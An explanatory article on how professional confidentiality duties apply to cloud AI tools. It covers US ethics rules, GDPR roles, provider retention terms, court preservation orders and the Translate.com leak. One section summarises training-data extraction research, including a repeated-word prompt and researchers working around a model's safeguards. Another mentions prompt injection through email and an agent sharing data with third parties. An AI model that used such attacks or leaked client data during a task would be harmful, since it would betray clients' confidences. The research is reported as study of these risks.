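# Professional confidentiality and the use of cloud AI tools

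## What does a professional's duty of confidentiality require?

Professional confidentiality is the obligation of lawyers, physicians, translators and members of some other occupations to protect what they learn in serving a client or patient. Cloud AI tools, such as chatbots, machine translation and software that takes notes of meetings, create a new difficulty because they process text, sound or files on a provider's computers, so nobody can use one without sending the provider the material. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract gives the contract to another company, and a translator who runs a client's letter through a translation website does the same with the letter. A physician whose note-taking software records a consultation gives the provider the patient's voice as well as their words.

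Four separate sets of rules may apply to that act. People use the word "confidential" for all of them, which causes confusion because a professional can satisfy one and break another.

| | Who owes it | What it covers | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical duty of confidentiality | The professional | What the professional learns in serving the client or patient | Professional discipline; in some countries, criminal punishment |
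| Legal privilege | Strictly, no one: the client holds it and may invoke it | Communications between client and lawyer about legal advice | Opponents may get the communications and use them in court |
| Data protection law | Organisations that handle personal data, whatever their trade | Information about identifiable people | Fines and orders from a regulator; claims by the people concerned |
| Confidentiality clause | Whoever agreed to the contract | Whatever the clause defines | Damages, or the end of the contract |

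Lawyers run into the difference between the first two most often. According to the comments in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), privilege applies in court and similar proceedings, where someone is trying to compel evidence from a lawyer. The ethical duty applies everywhere else, and to information from any source. Suppose a lawyer hears from a neighbour that a client plans to sell a house that is in dispute. The lawyer must keep this confidential, but the remark is not privileged because it did not come from the client. The usual reason for privilege, according to *§6.1 Introduction to the Duty of Confidentiality*, is that clients would hold back embarrassing facts if a court could later make them or their lawyers testify. Disclosure to an outsider can destroy the privilege, which lawyers call waiver. (US law also has work product protection, which shields material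 prepared for litigation and has its own test for waiver.) So an ethics committee may approve a practice that a judge still finds waived the client's privilege.

Data protection law applies to more organisations than professional confidentiality does, including shoe shops as well as hospitals, but it covers only information about people. An unannounced merger or a draft patent may contain little or no personal data and still fall within a lawyer's ethical duty.

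A confidentiality clause is weak because it binds only the parties to the contract. California Healthline's *Transcriber Threatened To Post Medical Information From University of California-San Francisco* describes a case from 2003. The university's medical center had sent doctors' dictation to a transcription firm in Sausalito for 20 years. That firm passed work to a transcriber in Florida, who passed it to another in Texas, who passed it to a woman in Pakistan. She believed the Texan owed her $500, so she emailed the hospital, attached real dictation files and threatened to put patient records on the internet. She withdrew the threat after the transcriber in Florida agreed to pay part of the money. The hospital had not known that the work would leave the country, and it never received evidence that she had destroyed the files. It then revised its contracts to require notice of all subcontracting.

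A contract gives some leverage over the company that signed it. In October 2007, when patient files on the systems of a vendor, Target America, turned out to be potentially accessible online, UCSF ended the agreement and got its information back, saying that the vendor's handling of the incident had breached the contract. Letters to patients went out in April 2008 (UCSF, 2008).

### Lawyers, physicians and translators

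The central text for American lawyers is Rule 1.6 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, publishes the Model Rules as a template. States adopt them with changes, and the state versions bind lawyers.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6(a)* protects "information relating to the representation of a client". A lawyer may reveal it only with the client's informed consent, with implied authority because the client's work calls for the disclosure, or where paragraph (b) allows it. Informed consent means the client agrees after hearing the risks, benefits and alternatives. Implied authority covers disclosures any client would expect, such as conceding an indisputable fact or discussing the case with colleagues in the same firm.

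Paragraph (b) has seven exceptions. A lawyer may reveal what is reasonably necessary:

1. to prevent death or serious injury;
2. to stop a client from using the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud that would cause serious financial harm;
3. to prevent or repair the damage from such a crime or fraud;
4. to get advice on the lawyer's own compliance with the rules;
5. to pursue or defend a dispute about the lawyer's own conduct or fees;
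6. to comply with other law or a court order;
7. to check for conflicts of interest when lawyers change firms or firms merge.

Nothing on that list permits a lawyer to reveal client information just because an outside service is convenient. A lawyer who shares it with a software company therefore needs either consent or implied authority.

The phrase "information relating to the representation" covers more than most people would guess. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part I* (2014) describes how the duty expanded. The ABA's 1969 Model Code protected privileged communications and "secrets", meaning other information that the client had asked the lawyer to keep quiet or that could embarrass or harm the client. The 1983 Model Rules dropped those limits. In 2009, a Nevada ethics committee concluded that the rule, read literally, covers harmless and even public facts. Its examples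 of actions that call for forethought included taking a file to a photocopy shop and calling in an outside computer technician, though it also asked everyone to use common sense. The Bloomberg article calls the standard "ridiculously overbroad", which seems fair if a lawyer could be disciplined for using a photocopy shop. Still, under this standard a prompt can contain protected information even if nothing in it is secret.

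Removing the client's name may not be enough. In its comments, the Supreme Court of Missouri extends the prohibition on revealing client information to disclosures that could reasonably lead a third person to that information. A lawyer may discuss a case as a hypothetical only if there is no reasonable likelihood that the listener could identify the client or the situation.

Paragraph (c) separately requires "reasonable efforts to prevent the inadvertent or unauthorized disclosure of" client information, as well as unauthorized access to it. A leak is not in itself a violation if the lawyer took reasonable care. In an opinion on data breaches that PubKGroup summarises, the ABA's ethics committee likewise said that failing to detect a hacker despite reasonable efforts is not in itself a violation, though it also required lawyers to tell clients when someone has breached their sensitive data.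 Paragraph (c) therefore governs what gets out by accident or theft, while (a) governs what a lawyer reveals on purpose. Pasting a client's letter into a chatbot is a deliberate act, so (a) comes first.

States differ on the exceptions. The ABA text lets a lawyer reveal information to prevent a death, while North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) requires it. Missouri leaves out the two exceptions for financial crime and fraud.

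Medical secrecy goes back at least to the Hippocratic Oath, and today it rests on professional codes and statutes, including HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It has more exceptions than the lawyer's duty, since the law requires physicians to report child abuse, for example, and to supply data to government agencies. In Germany, a physician or lawyer who unlawfully discloses a patient's or client's secret commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine.

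Translators' clients are in a weaker position. In many countries anyone may set up as a translator, and the profession's codes mostly bind translators who choose to join an association. The Institute of Translation and Interpreting's *Code of Professional Conduct*, whose current version took effect in October 2025, is typical. It requires members to protect client information, and members who breach it may face disciplinary action. The code doesn't bind translators who never joined, so their clients have to rely on data protection law and the contract, if there is one.

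### Outside helpers before AI

Professionals have always relied on other people to help keep their clients' secrets. By 1937 the ABA's canons extended the lawyer's duty to the lawyer's employees, and the 1969 Model Code gave the reason. *EC 4-2*, one of its explanatory provisions, called it common knowledge that running a law office exposes confidential papers to secretaries, and concluded that lawyers must choose and train their staff with care. The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 386* applied this standard to a lawyer who wanted to hire a part-time secretary who also worked for a firm that was sometimes on the other side. It told the lawyer to make reasonable inquiries first, including about her character and her other job.

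*EC 4-3* let a lawyer give "limited information" from client files to an outside agency for bookkeeping, data processing, printing and similar purposes, so long as the lawyer chose the agency carefully and warned it to keep the information confidential. The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 473* (1977) considered whether a lawyer whose outside accountants handled client trust accounts had to tell the client. The committee thought telling the client was the better practice, but that the Code did not require it where the client could have foreseen the disclosure and would not reasonably object. The lawyer could not assume the client would accept the disclosure if the client had said to tell no one.

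Thirty years later the ABA was stricter. The American Bar Association's *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) deals with outsourcing of every kind, from the local photocopy shop and the vendor that maintains a firm's computers to lawyers abroad who draft patent applications. The committee had no objection to the practice as such, provided the lawyer stayed responsible for the result and supervised the people doing the work. It recommended reference checks, and for sensitive material an investigation of the provider's premises, network and "perhaps even its recycling and refuse disposal procedures". It strongly advised written confidentiality agreements. Lawyers were also to consider whether authorities in the provider's country could seize the documents, and to verify that the provider did not work for the client's opponents on the same or a related matter. (It is difficult to see how anyone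 would apply that last check to a company with millions of customers.)

The 2008 opinion's rule on consent matters most for AI. In 1988 the committee had decided that a firm need not ordinarily tell clients about a temporary lawyer, because a closely supervised temp is effectively an employee. The later opinion limits that reasoning to cases of close supervision. The committee held that in a typical outsourcing relationship, a firm may not reveal any protected information without the client's informed consent, because its implied authority to disclose doesn't cover relationships where it "lacks effective supervision and control". The Virginia State Bar's *Revisions to LEO 1850 regarding the outsourcing of legal* (2021) makes a similar distinction. A lawyer whom a firm regularly hires, and who works under direct supervision with full access to client information, counts as part of the firm,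 but a research company that writes briefs for the firm to incorporate does not.

Taken literally, the ABA's 2008 opinion would require informed consent for using a photocopy shop, which seems inconsistent with what New York had said about accountants. But New York was addressing limited information shared for office purposes that a client would expect, while the ABA was addressing substantive work by people the client has never heard of, and an AI tool can be used for either.

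The ABA has since widened the duty to supervise. According to the insurer CNA, it changed "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance" in the title of Rule 5.3 and added a comment on nonlawyers outside the firm. "Assistance" can include a company's services, even when there is no individual assistant to interview.

German law allows physicians and lawyers to reveal secrets to outside people who take part in their work, as far as using the service requires it. Unlike the American ethics rules, which bind only the lawyer, German law makes these helpers subject to criminal punishment if they pass a secret on. The professional is also liable if a helper leaks a secret and the professional had not taken care to put that helper under a formal obligation of secrecy.

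Email and cloud storage went down another path, where the question was security and consent played a smaller part. In 1999 the ABA's committee had found that lawyers could reasonably expect privacy in unencrypted email. It returned to the subject in May 2017, in Formal Opinion 477R. Ezel's *ABA 2017-05-22*, a vendor's digest of the opinion, quotes the conclusion that unencrypted routine email "generally remains an acceptable method of lawyer-client communication", along with the warning that relying on it is "not always reasonable". The committee declined to write a checklist of required measures. It told lawyers to weigh, case by case:

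- how sensitive the information is;
- how likely disclosure is without further safeguards;
- what those safeguards would cost;
- how difficult they are to put in place;
- how far they would get in the way of representing the client.

Under this test, a lawyer can confirm the time of a meeting by ordinary email, but a witness's medical file probably needs encryption. For highly sensitive material, the lawyer should also discuss the risks with the client, who may insist on more protection. Lawyers are also expected to vet their technology vendors. The opinion is advisory, like all the ABA's ethics opinions, and because its test is flexible, a lawyer who weighs the factors honestly may still find out only afterwards whether a disciplinary board agrees. Lawyers in California who run their whole practice on a vendor's servers owe the same duties as colleagues with a traditional office, but may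 have to take extra steps to meet them.

### Controllers and processors

European data protection law classifies outside helpers by who makes the decisions about personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2020) explains the two roles under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute. A controller decides why and how personal data is processed (the "purposes and means"). A processor is a separate organisation that handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. It may decide practical details, such as which suitable technical measures to use, but may not process the data for its own purposes.

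The law requires a binding written contract between them. Under it the processor must:

- act only on documented instructions;
- make sure that the people who handle the data have committed themselves to confidentiality;
- respect conditions on bringing in further processors, the point at which the San Francisco transcription chain went wrong;
- delete or return the data at the end;
- submit to audits.

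Regulators can fine either party.

In the Board's view, whether a company is a controller or a processor depends on what it actually does, whatever the contract calls it. The draft guidelines, as quoted in the National Law Review, give the example of an accounting firm working for a client. The firm is a controller if it decides for itself what data an audit needs and how long to keep them, but a processor if the client gives it very detailed instructions and the law imposes no specific duties on it. On this reasoning, law firms and medical practices will often be controllers because they exercise their own professional judgment.

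A processor that goes beyond its instructions and sets its own purposes infringes the GDPR, and the law then treats it as a controller for that part of the processing. An AI provider that translates a letter and does nothing else with the text looks like a processor. If it also decides to keep the letter to improve its own models, it has its own purpose, and under the Board's test it would be a controller for that use, however the contract describes it.

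A data processing contract does not settle the professional's other duties. The Board treats controller and processor as concepts of data protection law, to be interpreted mainly under that law. Even if the contract is flawless, a lawyer may still have "revealed" information under an ethics rule, and a court may still find waiver.

### Filing cabinet, assistant or stranger

The older precedents suggest three ways to think about sending text to an AI provider, with different results. If the provider is like a rented filing cabinet, the email and cloud storage precedents apply, and a lawyer mainly has to take reasonable care over security. If it is more like an outside assistant, the lawyer must vet and supervise it, and the 2008 opinion suggests asking the client first. If using it amounts to telling a stranger, the lawyer has revealed client information without authority unless the client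 agreed, and may also have put privilege at risk.

None of the three comparisons fits well. An AI tool has to process the meaning of the text to answer, which a storage company has no need to do. Unlike software, an assistant can take a warning seriously and lose a job for ignoring it. The provider is not quite a stranger either, if it has promised by contract to keep the text confidential. The ABA did not address generative AI directly until its Formal Opinion 512 in 2024, and which comparison to use depends heavily on facts the professional can't see while using the tool: whether the provider stores the text, who can read it there, and whether the company may use it for its own purposes.

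## What happens to client text after it is sent to a cloud AI service?

A provider that receives a client's letter usually makes several copies and deletes them on different schedules. Which copies exist depends on the account, the settings and sometimes which button the professional pressed, but the letter follows much the same path at all the large providers.

### From upload to deletion

Client text first travels over an encrypted connection, which stops outsiders from reading it on the way. The provider then has to decrypt it, because a model can't work on encrypted text. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests sent to its region-specific American and European addresses. In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI promises to encrypt business data again in storage, and customers can arrange to control the keys.

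The provider's software next cuts the text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, from which the model calculates its reply. *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, by the barrister Fields, explains this clearly but goes too far in concluding that what remains in the system, if anything, is "geometry". That is a fair description of the model, but the service also includes logs, and OpenAI's may contain the prompt and the reply themselves. Even the numbers give little protection, since Cornell researchers cited by Fields recovered names, dates and financial details from stored lists of this kind.

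When a customer's own software sends text to an OpenAI model through the company's API, OpenAI by default keeps a log of the request for up to 30 days to check for abuse. It may keep the log longer if the law requires it or if it needs the log to prevent harm. Some features also store data for later use, such as conversations or uploaded files, often until the customer deletes it.

Automated classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse, check what customers send, and people read some of it too. OpenAI lets authorized staff and contractors see consumer chats to investigate abuse, answer support requests, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that reviewers, including contractors, read a subset of consumer chats. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before contractors see them. This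 hides the lawyer's identity, but if a chat includes a letter with the client's name and address, those presumably stay in.

Anthropic may keep a chat longer if a classifier flags it. Its *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep a flagged chat for two years and the classifier's scores for seven. This could matter to criminal defense lawyers, because their ordinary files often describe threats, drugs and fraud.

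Subcontractors may hold copies as well. OpenAI stores consumer content on its own systems and those of its service providers "in the US and around the world", and may send portions to those providers for labeling or safety work. A customer can also use a model through another company's cloud. If a firm uses Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and the firm has to read Amazon's terms. Legal or medical software built on a model adds another company to the chain, much as each transcriber did in the San Francisco case.

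A cloud AI provider may still hold client text after the user deletes the chat. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's view at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. ChatGPT may also save an uploaded letter separately in a library, and the user has to delete it there too. For business customers, OpenAI warns that backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 more days. Google keeps consumer chats that a reviewer has seen for up to three years after the user deletes them.

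### Does the model learn from the letter?

A company trains a model in long runs on a large collection of text and then releases the result, and answering questions does not change it. The model therefore doesn't learn from each prompt as it arrives, although many people believe that it does and that a secret typed on Monday could come out in a stranger's chat on Tuesday. Google Cloud's *Data governance and generative AI* describes Google's foundation models as "frozen".

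Chatbots seem to remember things because their software gives the model stored text. Within a conversation, the software normally sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one. ChatGPT can also save "memories" about a user, and Gemini can refer to the user's past chats. In both cases, the software adds stored text to the same user's later conversations without changing the model.

The risk from training is slower. If the provider keeps the letter and includes it in a later training run, a future model will learn from it. Deletion can then come too late. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted chat for future training, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

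A model in training learns to predict the next token of its training text. It mostly learns general patterns, but it also memorizes some passages word for word. Someone can sometimes extract these passages by supplying the opening words or using another trick. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began to produce training text. With about $200 worth of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word, some of which included people's contact details.

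Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial models again in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave the models the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the book nearly verbatim, and Grok 3 reproduced 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% after the researchers worked around its safeguards, whereas GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. Companies have since replaced all four models.

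Those percentages don't apply to a client's letter, because copies of a famous novel are all over the internet and repetition makes memorization much more likely. Repetition isn't strictly necessary, though. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted about 600 passages from the older model GPT-2, including some that each appeared in only one training document. Fields accepts as "broadly fair" the claim that one document dissolves among billions and nobody can retrieve it, which seems too generous. The chance that a model has memorized any particular letter is probably small, and a stranger would also have to find the right prompt to extract it. A lawyer has more reason to worry about the stored copy, which anyone with access can open.

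### What the companies promise

Anthropic's consumer terms changed the most. Under an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic did not train on chats unless its systems had flagged them or the user had reported them or opted in. On August 28, Anthropic published its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and began asking everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats. Existing users had until October 8 to accept the new terms and decide. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. If users agree, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days.

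The change applied to new and resumed chats, so a lawyer who agreed and then reopened an old conversation about a client brought that conversation under the new terms. It didn't apply to business accounts. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists the retention periods for those accounts. Google likewise has separate terms for business customers of Workspace, its office software. The table gives the main terms as of late 2026.

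| Account | Training | How long the company keeps chats | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Staff and contractors, for the purposes described above |
| OpenAI, business | No, unless the customer opts in | API logs up to 30 days; administrators set the period for ChatGPT Enterprise | Depends on the retention arrangement |
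| Anthropic, consumer | Only if the user allows it | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years for training data | Automated by default for the newest models |
| Anthropic, business | No, unless the customer gives permission | API text up to 30 days; saved chats until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | Automated by default for the newest models; customers can opt for fully automated review |
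| Google, consumer | Yes, unless the user turns off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years after human review | Yes; for safety purposes even with the setting off |
| Google, business | No, unless the customer gives permission | Gemini app: 18 months by default, and administrators can change it | No, unless the customer gives permission |

Google's default retention period for the Gemini app is 18 months in both business and consumer accounts, although people often assume that a business account means the company keeps nothing. Business customers get a promise about how their data is used, and their administrator can shorten the retention period. Consumers get a warning instead of that promise. OpenAI asks them not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", and Google's notice has a similar line about confidential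 information.

Translation services have made the same distinction between free and paid users. In the early 2020s, DeepL, a German company, reserved the right to keep texts from its free translator for a limited time and train on them, but promised to delete paying customers' texts after translating them. Companies can change such terms, as Anthropic did, so a translator needs to check the version in force when using the service.

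All three AI companies will give data to authorities that make a valid legal demand. OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives American law enforcement the content of chats, but only a subpoena or similar order for other user information. It makes an exception to these requirements for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. It normally tells the user before disclosing anything. At an agency's request, it will preserve data for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency asks again.

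Anthropic has similar rules. If an authority requests a business customer's data, Anthropic will generally ask the authority to approach the customer first. This is very useful to a law firm, which can then claim privilege before the provider discloses anything. Google processes consumer data to meet any "enforceable governmental request".

OpenAI's rules on warrants cover only governments, not private litigants, who go through the courts. The company's general privacy policy is looser. Under it, OpenAI may share data with authorities, "industry peers" and other third parties if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to comply with a legal obligation (OpenAI, 2026).

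### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention is the strongest of the ordinary contract terms. The provider processes the text, returns the answer and stores neither. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company calls this "a clear promise" to eligible API customers. Customers need OpenAI's approval, however, and several things fall outside the promise:

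- Some features store data anyway. OpenAI keeps files that customers upload through its file service until they delete them, or until an expiry date they have set.
- If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for people to review.
- Text that the model sends to an outside service falls under that service's terms.
- OpenAI may withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. In cases of severe risk, its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

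The last item appears to conflict with the August announcement, in which OpenAI said that its staff do not get access to customer content even when its systems flag it. The announcement describes the normal arrangement, but the developer terms allow OpenAI to make exceptions.

Anthropic's exceptions are wider. Its original form of zero data retention does not cover the ordinary chat windows of its Team and Enterprise plans, so a firm could have a business account without zero data retention. Anthropic may also keep flagged text for up to two years under any arrangement. Even when it stores no text, it keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

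Since June 2026, Anthropic has also required 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Claude Fable 5.2, the newest on general release. The company argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that serious misuse can consist of many small tasks across several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. This is a reasonable argument about hackers, but the requirement left law firms and hospitals to choose between the best model and the strictest retention term.

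Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on the difference between the two companies in August, when OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing. This system looks for patterns across requests while the text stays in storage the customer controls, and sends OpenAI only a limited warning signal. Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which can also keep the monitored text in the customer's own cloud account, and offered some customers temporary zero data retention until the new system was ready.

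When a law firm adopts either system, the firm, not the AI company, holds the copy of its prompts. The firm has to secure that copy, and an opponent in litigation may ask for it.

### When a court overrides the deletion date

Every deletion promise above has an exception for legal obligations, which affected a very large number of people in 2025. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted it to keep users' chats as possible evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had asked it to delete. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, OpenAI didn't tell users until June 5. For about three weeks, a lawyer who deleted a client's letter from ChatGPT could not have learned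 from OpenAI that the company was keeping it.

OpenAI opposed the order, and its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the accounts affected. The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention. The order therefore applied to a small firm on the Team plan, even though that is a business account, but not to a large firm on Enterprise.

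OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, and its ordinary deletion schedule applies again. In an update that October, the company said it still held some user data from April to September 2025 in a system that only a small legal and security team could access. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It had not given the saved data to the Times and said it would resist doing so.

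A second dispute in the same litigation concerned chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. The plaintiffs asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand them over. According to OpenAI, the sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and left out business and API customers.

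*United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a ruling on privilege, quotes the January order as holding that users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to the platform and that it "retains in the normal course of its business". On that reasoning, a stored chat is easier for an opponent to obtain because the company already keeps it. The May order had only stopped deletion, whereas the January order allowed the other side's lawyers to obtain users' conversations.

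### Agents with access to folders and email

An AI agent with standing access to a mailbox or folder can send client text to the model without the professional choosing each document. If a lawyer asks it for the date of a hearing, the agent may search the whole mailbox, open messages from several other clients and pass their text to the model, while showing the lawyer only the date.

Google's consumer agent of this kind, Gemini Spark, can use connected apps, websites where the user is logged in and, on a Mac, local folders the user has added. It works only with Keep Activity on, the setting that also allows Google to train on chats. Consumers who want the agent therefore cannot use the main privacy control, which is turning that setting off. Google warns that Gemini may make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly", and tells users to supervise it closely.

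The business version of Google's agent can open only what the user has permission to open. That helps a large firm that already keeps its teams out of one another's files, but it does little for a sole practitioner who has access to everything. Incoming mail is also a risk because a stranger can hide instructions in a message for the agent to follow (prompt injection). Google says it checks for such attacks and excludes the content or blocks the action.

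Agents also leave longer records, since they need to keep track of what they have already done. Anthropic keeps transcripts from agents that it hosts for API customers until the customer deletes them, and its original zero data retention doesn't cover them. Its compliance system, from which business customers can retrieve records, stores transcripts of sessions on users' own machines for six years by default. When a user disconnects an app, OpenAI stops future access, but conversations that used the app's data stay until the user deletes them. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, in July 2026 the company added details about connected apps and multi-step tasks to its consumer privacy policy, including what it shares with an outside service when a user connects one.

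### One letter by three routes

Suppose a lawyer in Ohio needs an English translation of a Spanish letter from a client who wants to sue an employer. The letter names the client, a supervisor and a doctor. The lawyer could use a free translation site that keeps texts to improve its translations. Alternatively, the lawyer could paste the text into a personal ChatGPT account with the training setting on, then delete the chat that evening. A third option is to use the firm's own software, which sends the text through OpenAI's API with zero data retention. In all three cases, the lawyer still has their own copy of the letter.

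| Route | Who else holds a copy | For how long | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free translation site | The site, probably a hosting company, perhaps contractors | As long as its terms allow, which may be indefinitely | Its staff and contractors; authorities and litigants through legal process; anyone with a search engine if the text ends up online, as happened at Translate.com |
| Consumer chatbot | OpenAI and its service providers | Up to 30 days after deletion; longer if OpenAI has de-identified the chat or has a security or legal reason to keep it | Authorized staff and contractors; authorities, normally with a warrant; litigants through a court order; anyone who gets into the account before the lawyer deletes the chat |
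| API with zero data retention | No one in readable form, apart from any log in the firm's own software | OpenAI discards the text after answering; encrypted cache data may last up to 24 hours | Normally no one through OpenAI; anyone who can compel or hack the firm, if its software keeps a log |

Small differences in how the letter is sent can change how long it is kept. If the firm's software uploads it as a PDF through OpenAI's file service, OpenAI keeps the file until the firm deletes it or it expires, even though the firm has a zero data retention agreement. If the lawyer uploads the PDF to ChatGPT, it may stay in the library after the chat is deleted.

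Whether OpenAI keeps a deleted chat also depends on the date. If the lawyer had used the personal account in June 2025, Judge Wang's order would have required OpenAI to keep the deleted chat, and OpenAI may still have it. With zero data retention, OpenAI would have had no chat to preserve.

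## What has leaked through free translation sites and AI tools?

Translate.com is the clearest case of an online translation tool making confidential text public. The free site put its users' letters and emails on open web pages, where reporters found them through Google in 2017. In most later incidents with chatbots, an employee gave personal data to an AI company without permission, and there is no sign that a stranger read it. Regulators have mostly dealt with careless or unauthorized staff, although people who worry about AI tools tend to imagine publication.

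### Translate.com and Statoil

On September 3, 2017, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that employees of Statoil, Norway's state-run oil company, had discovered that anyone could use Google to find text people had typed into Translate.com. An expert NRK consulted then found plans for staff cuts and outsourcing, passwords, code information and contracts.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Statoil's. Quartz's *If you value your privacy, be careful with online translation tools* attributes contracts, plans for staff cuts and dismissal letters to the company, whereas Slator reports that NRK's expert found similar material but doesn't say whose it was. SC Magazine's *When free isn't worth it* adds that Statoil had its translations deleted and told NRK that nothing sensitive had leaked. United Language Group's *Machine Translation Breach Highlights Risks Associated With Online Tools*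 describes an email, still in Google's results, that appeared to tell an applicant that Statoil had turned them down for a job. United Language Group sells translation services, so it had a commercial reason to publicize the risk. Some of Statoil's correspondence was evidently public, but it is less certain that the plans for staff cuts were Statoil's. The applicant might also have considered the rejection email sensitive, despite the company's statement.

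Slator ran a few searches of its own and found:

- a physician's emails with a global pharmaceutical company about tax;
- late payment notices;
- a report on staff performance at a global investment bank;
- termination letters.

All of these contained full names, email addresses, phone numbers and other sensitive details. None is a patient's record or a lawyer's case file, although a lawyer might draft a termination letter and a translator might translate it. SlashGear's *Translation Website Exposes Trove Of Sensitive Documents To Public* mentions medical files and legal contracts as examples of what people used the site to translate, but this doesn't show that anyone found them in Google.

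Nobody seems to have counted the pages. Slator inferred from the site's heavy traffic and a few searches that there "must be millions" of them, which SlashGear changed to "possibly millions". Slator's estimate of the number of people affected was even less precise, at "thousands, if not hundreds of thousands". Even a correct count of pages would be hard to interpret, because one user might have translated a hundred sentences and many of the texts were probably harmless. The reporters' examples are good evidence of the kinds of material that were public, but very weak evidence of how much there was.

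### How the text reached Google

No hacker was involved. Translate.com used Microsoft's software to produce its translations, and it wanted people to improve on the results. The company explained its method in a blog post on September 6, 2017, which Quartz and SlashGear both quote. The text took roughly this path:

1. A user pasted in a letter and got a machine translation.
2. Translate.com stored the letter on a public page, so that any of its volunteer translators could open it and suggest something better.
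3. Google's and Microsoft's search engines, which automatically visit public pages and record what they say, added some of these pages to their indexes.
4. Someone who searched for a name or phrase from the letter could then find it.

The company could have prevented this by making volunteers log in. It could also have added a standard instruction for search engines not to list the pages, but anyone with the address could still have opened them.

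Maria Burud, Translate.com's vice president of sales, told Quartz that the company had stopped using volunteers as of the third quarter of 2015, so it no longer needed to store texts publicly. The Statoil documents were about two years old. If Burud was right, SlashGear was wrong to suggest that the company was continuing the practice. But it would also mean that the old pages stayed online for about two years after the company stopped needing them. The site's new terms would not have told a user in 2017 what had happened to a letter translated in 2015.

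### The company's answer

Translate.com said it had warned users. Its homepage had carried the notice "All translations will be sent to our community to improve accuracy", and its terms stated that everything users submitted "might potentially be publicly accessible".

The homepage notice was a weak warning. A reader could reasonably take "our community" to mean a group of translators, and would hardly guess that it included everyone with a search engine. The terms were clearer, but few people read a free website's terms before translating a paragraph. The notice is also no help to a professional. The client had been told nothing, but a lawyer who pasted in the client's letter below the notice had been told that strangers would read it, which undermines any claim to have taken reasonable care.

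People who wanted their text removed could email the company the link, but they first had to find the page. Someone who had used the site once, two years earlier, might not remember doing so, and a person named in a letter may never have known that anyone had translated it.

Removal wasn't always quick either. Statoil said it had asked Translate.com to take documents down on August 31, but NRK could still find them on September 3, according to Quartz. United Language Group reports that Translate.com said it had removed them on August 31. Both accounts could be true, because a search engine may keep showing a page for a while after the site deletes it.

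Burud apologized, but also told Quartz that anyone using a free online service, "whether it's ours or Google Translate", needed to be extremely careful and should de-identify the text. The company had a private version for businesses, and Burud said the free one wasn't meant for businesses with sensitive information. AI companies now make the same distinction between consumer and business accounts. The distinction is fair, but an employee who needs to read a foreign email before going home is likely to use whichever tool doesn't require a password.

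The Oslo Stock Exchange responded by blocking its employees' access to both Translate.com and Google Translate. Google's search engine had indexed Translate.com's pages, but Google Translate had not published anyone's text. Blocking both sites makes sense if the exchange did not want its text going to any outside company without a contract, though employees still have to read the same foreign-language emails.

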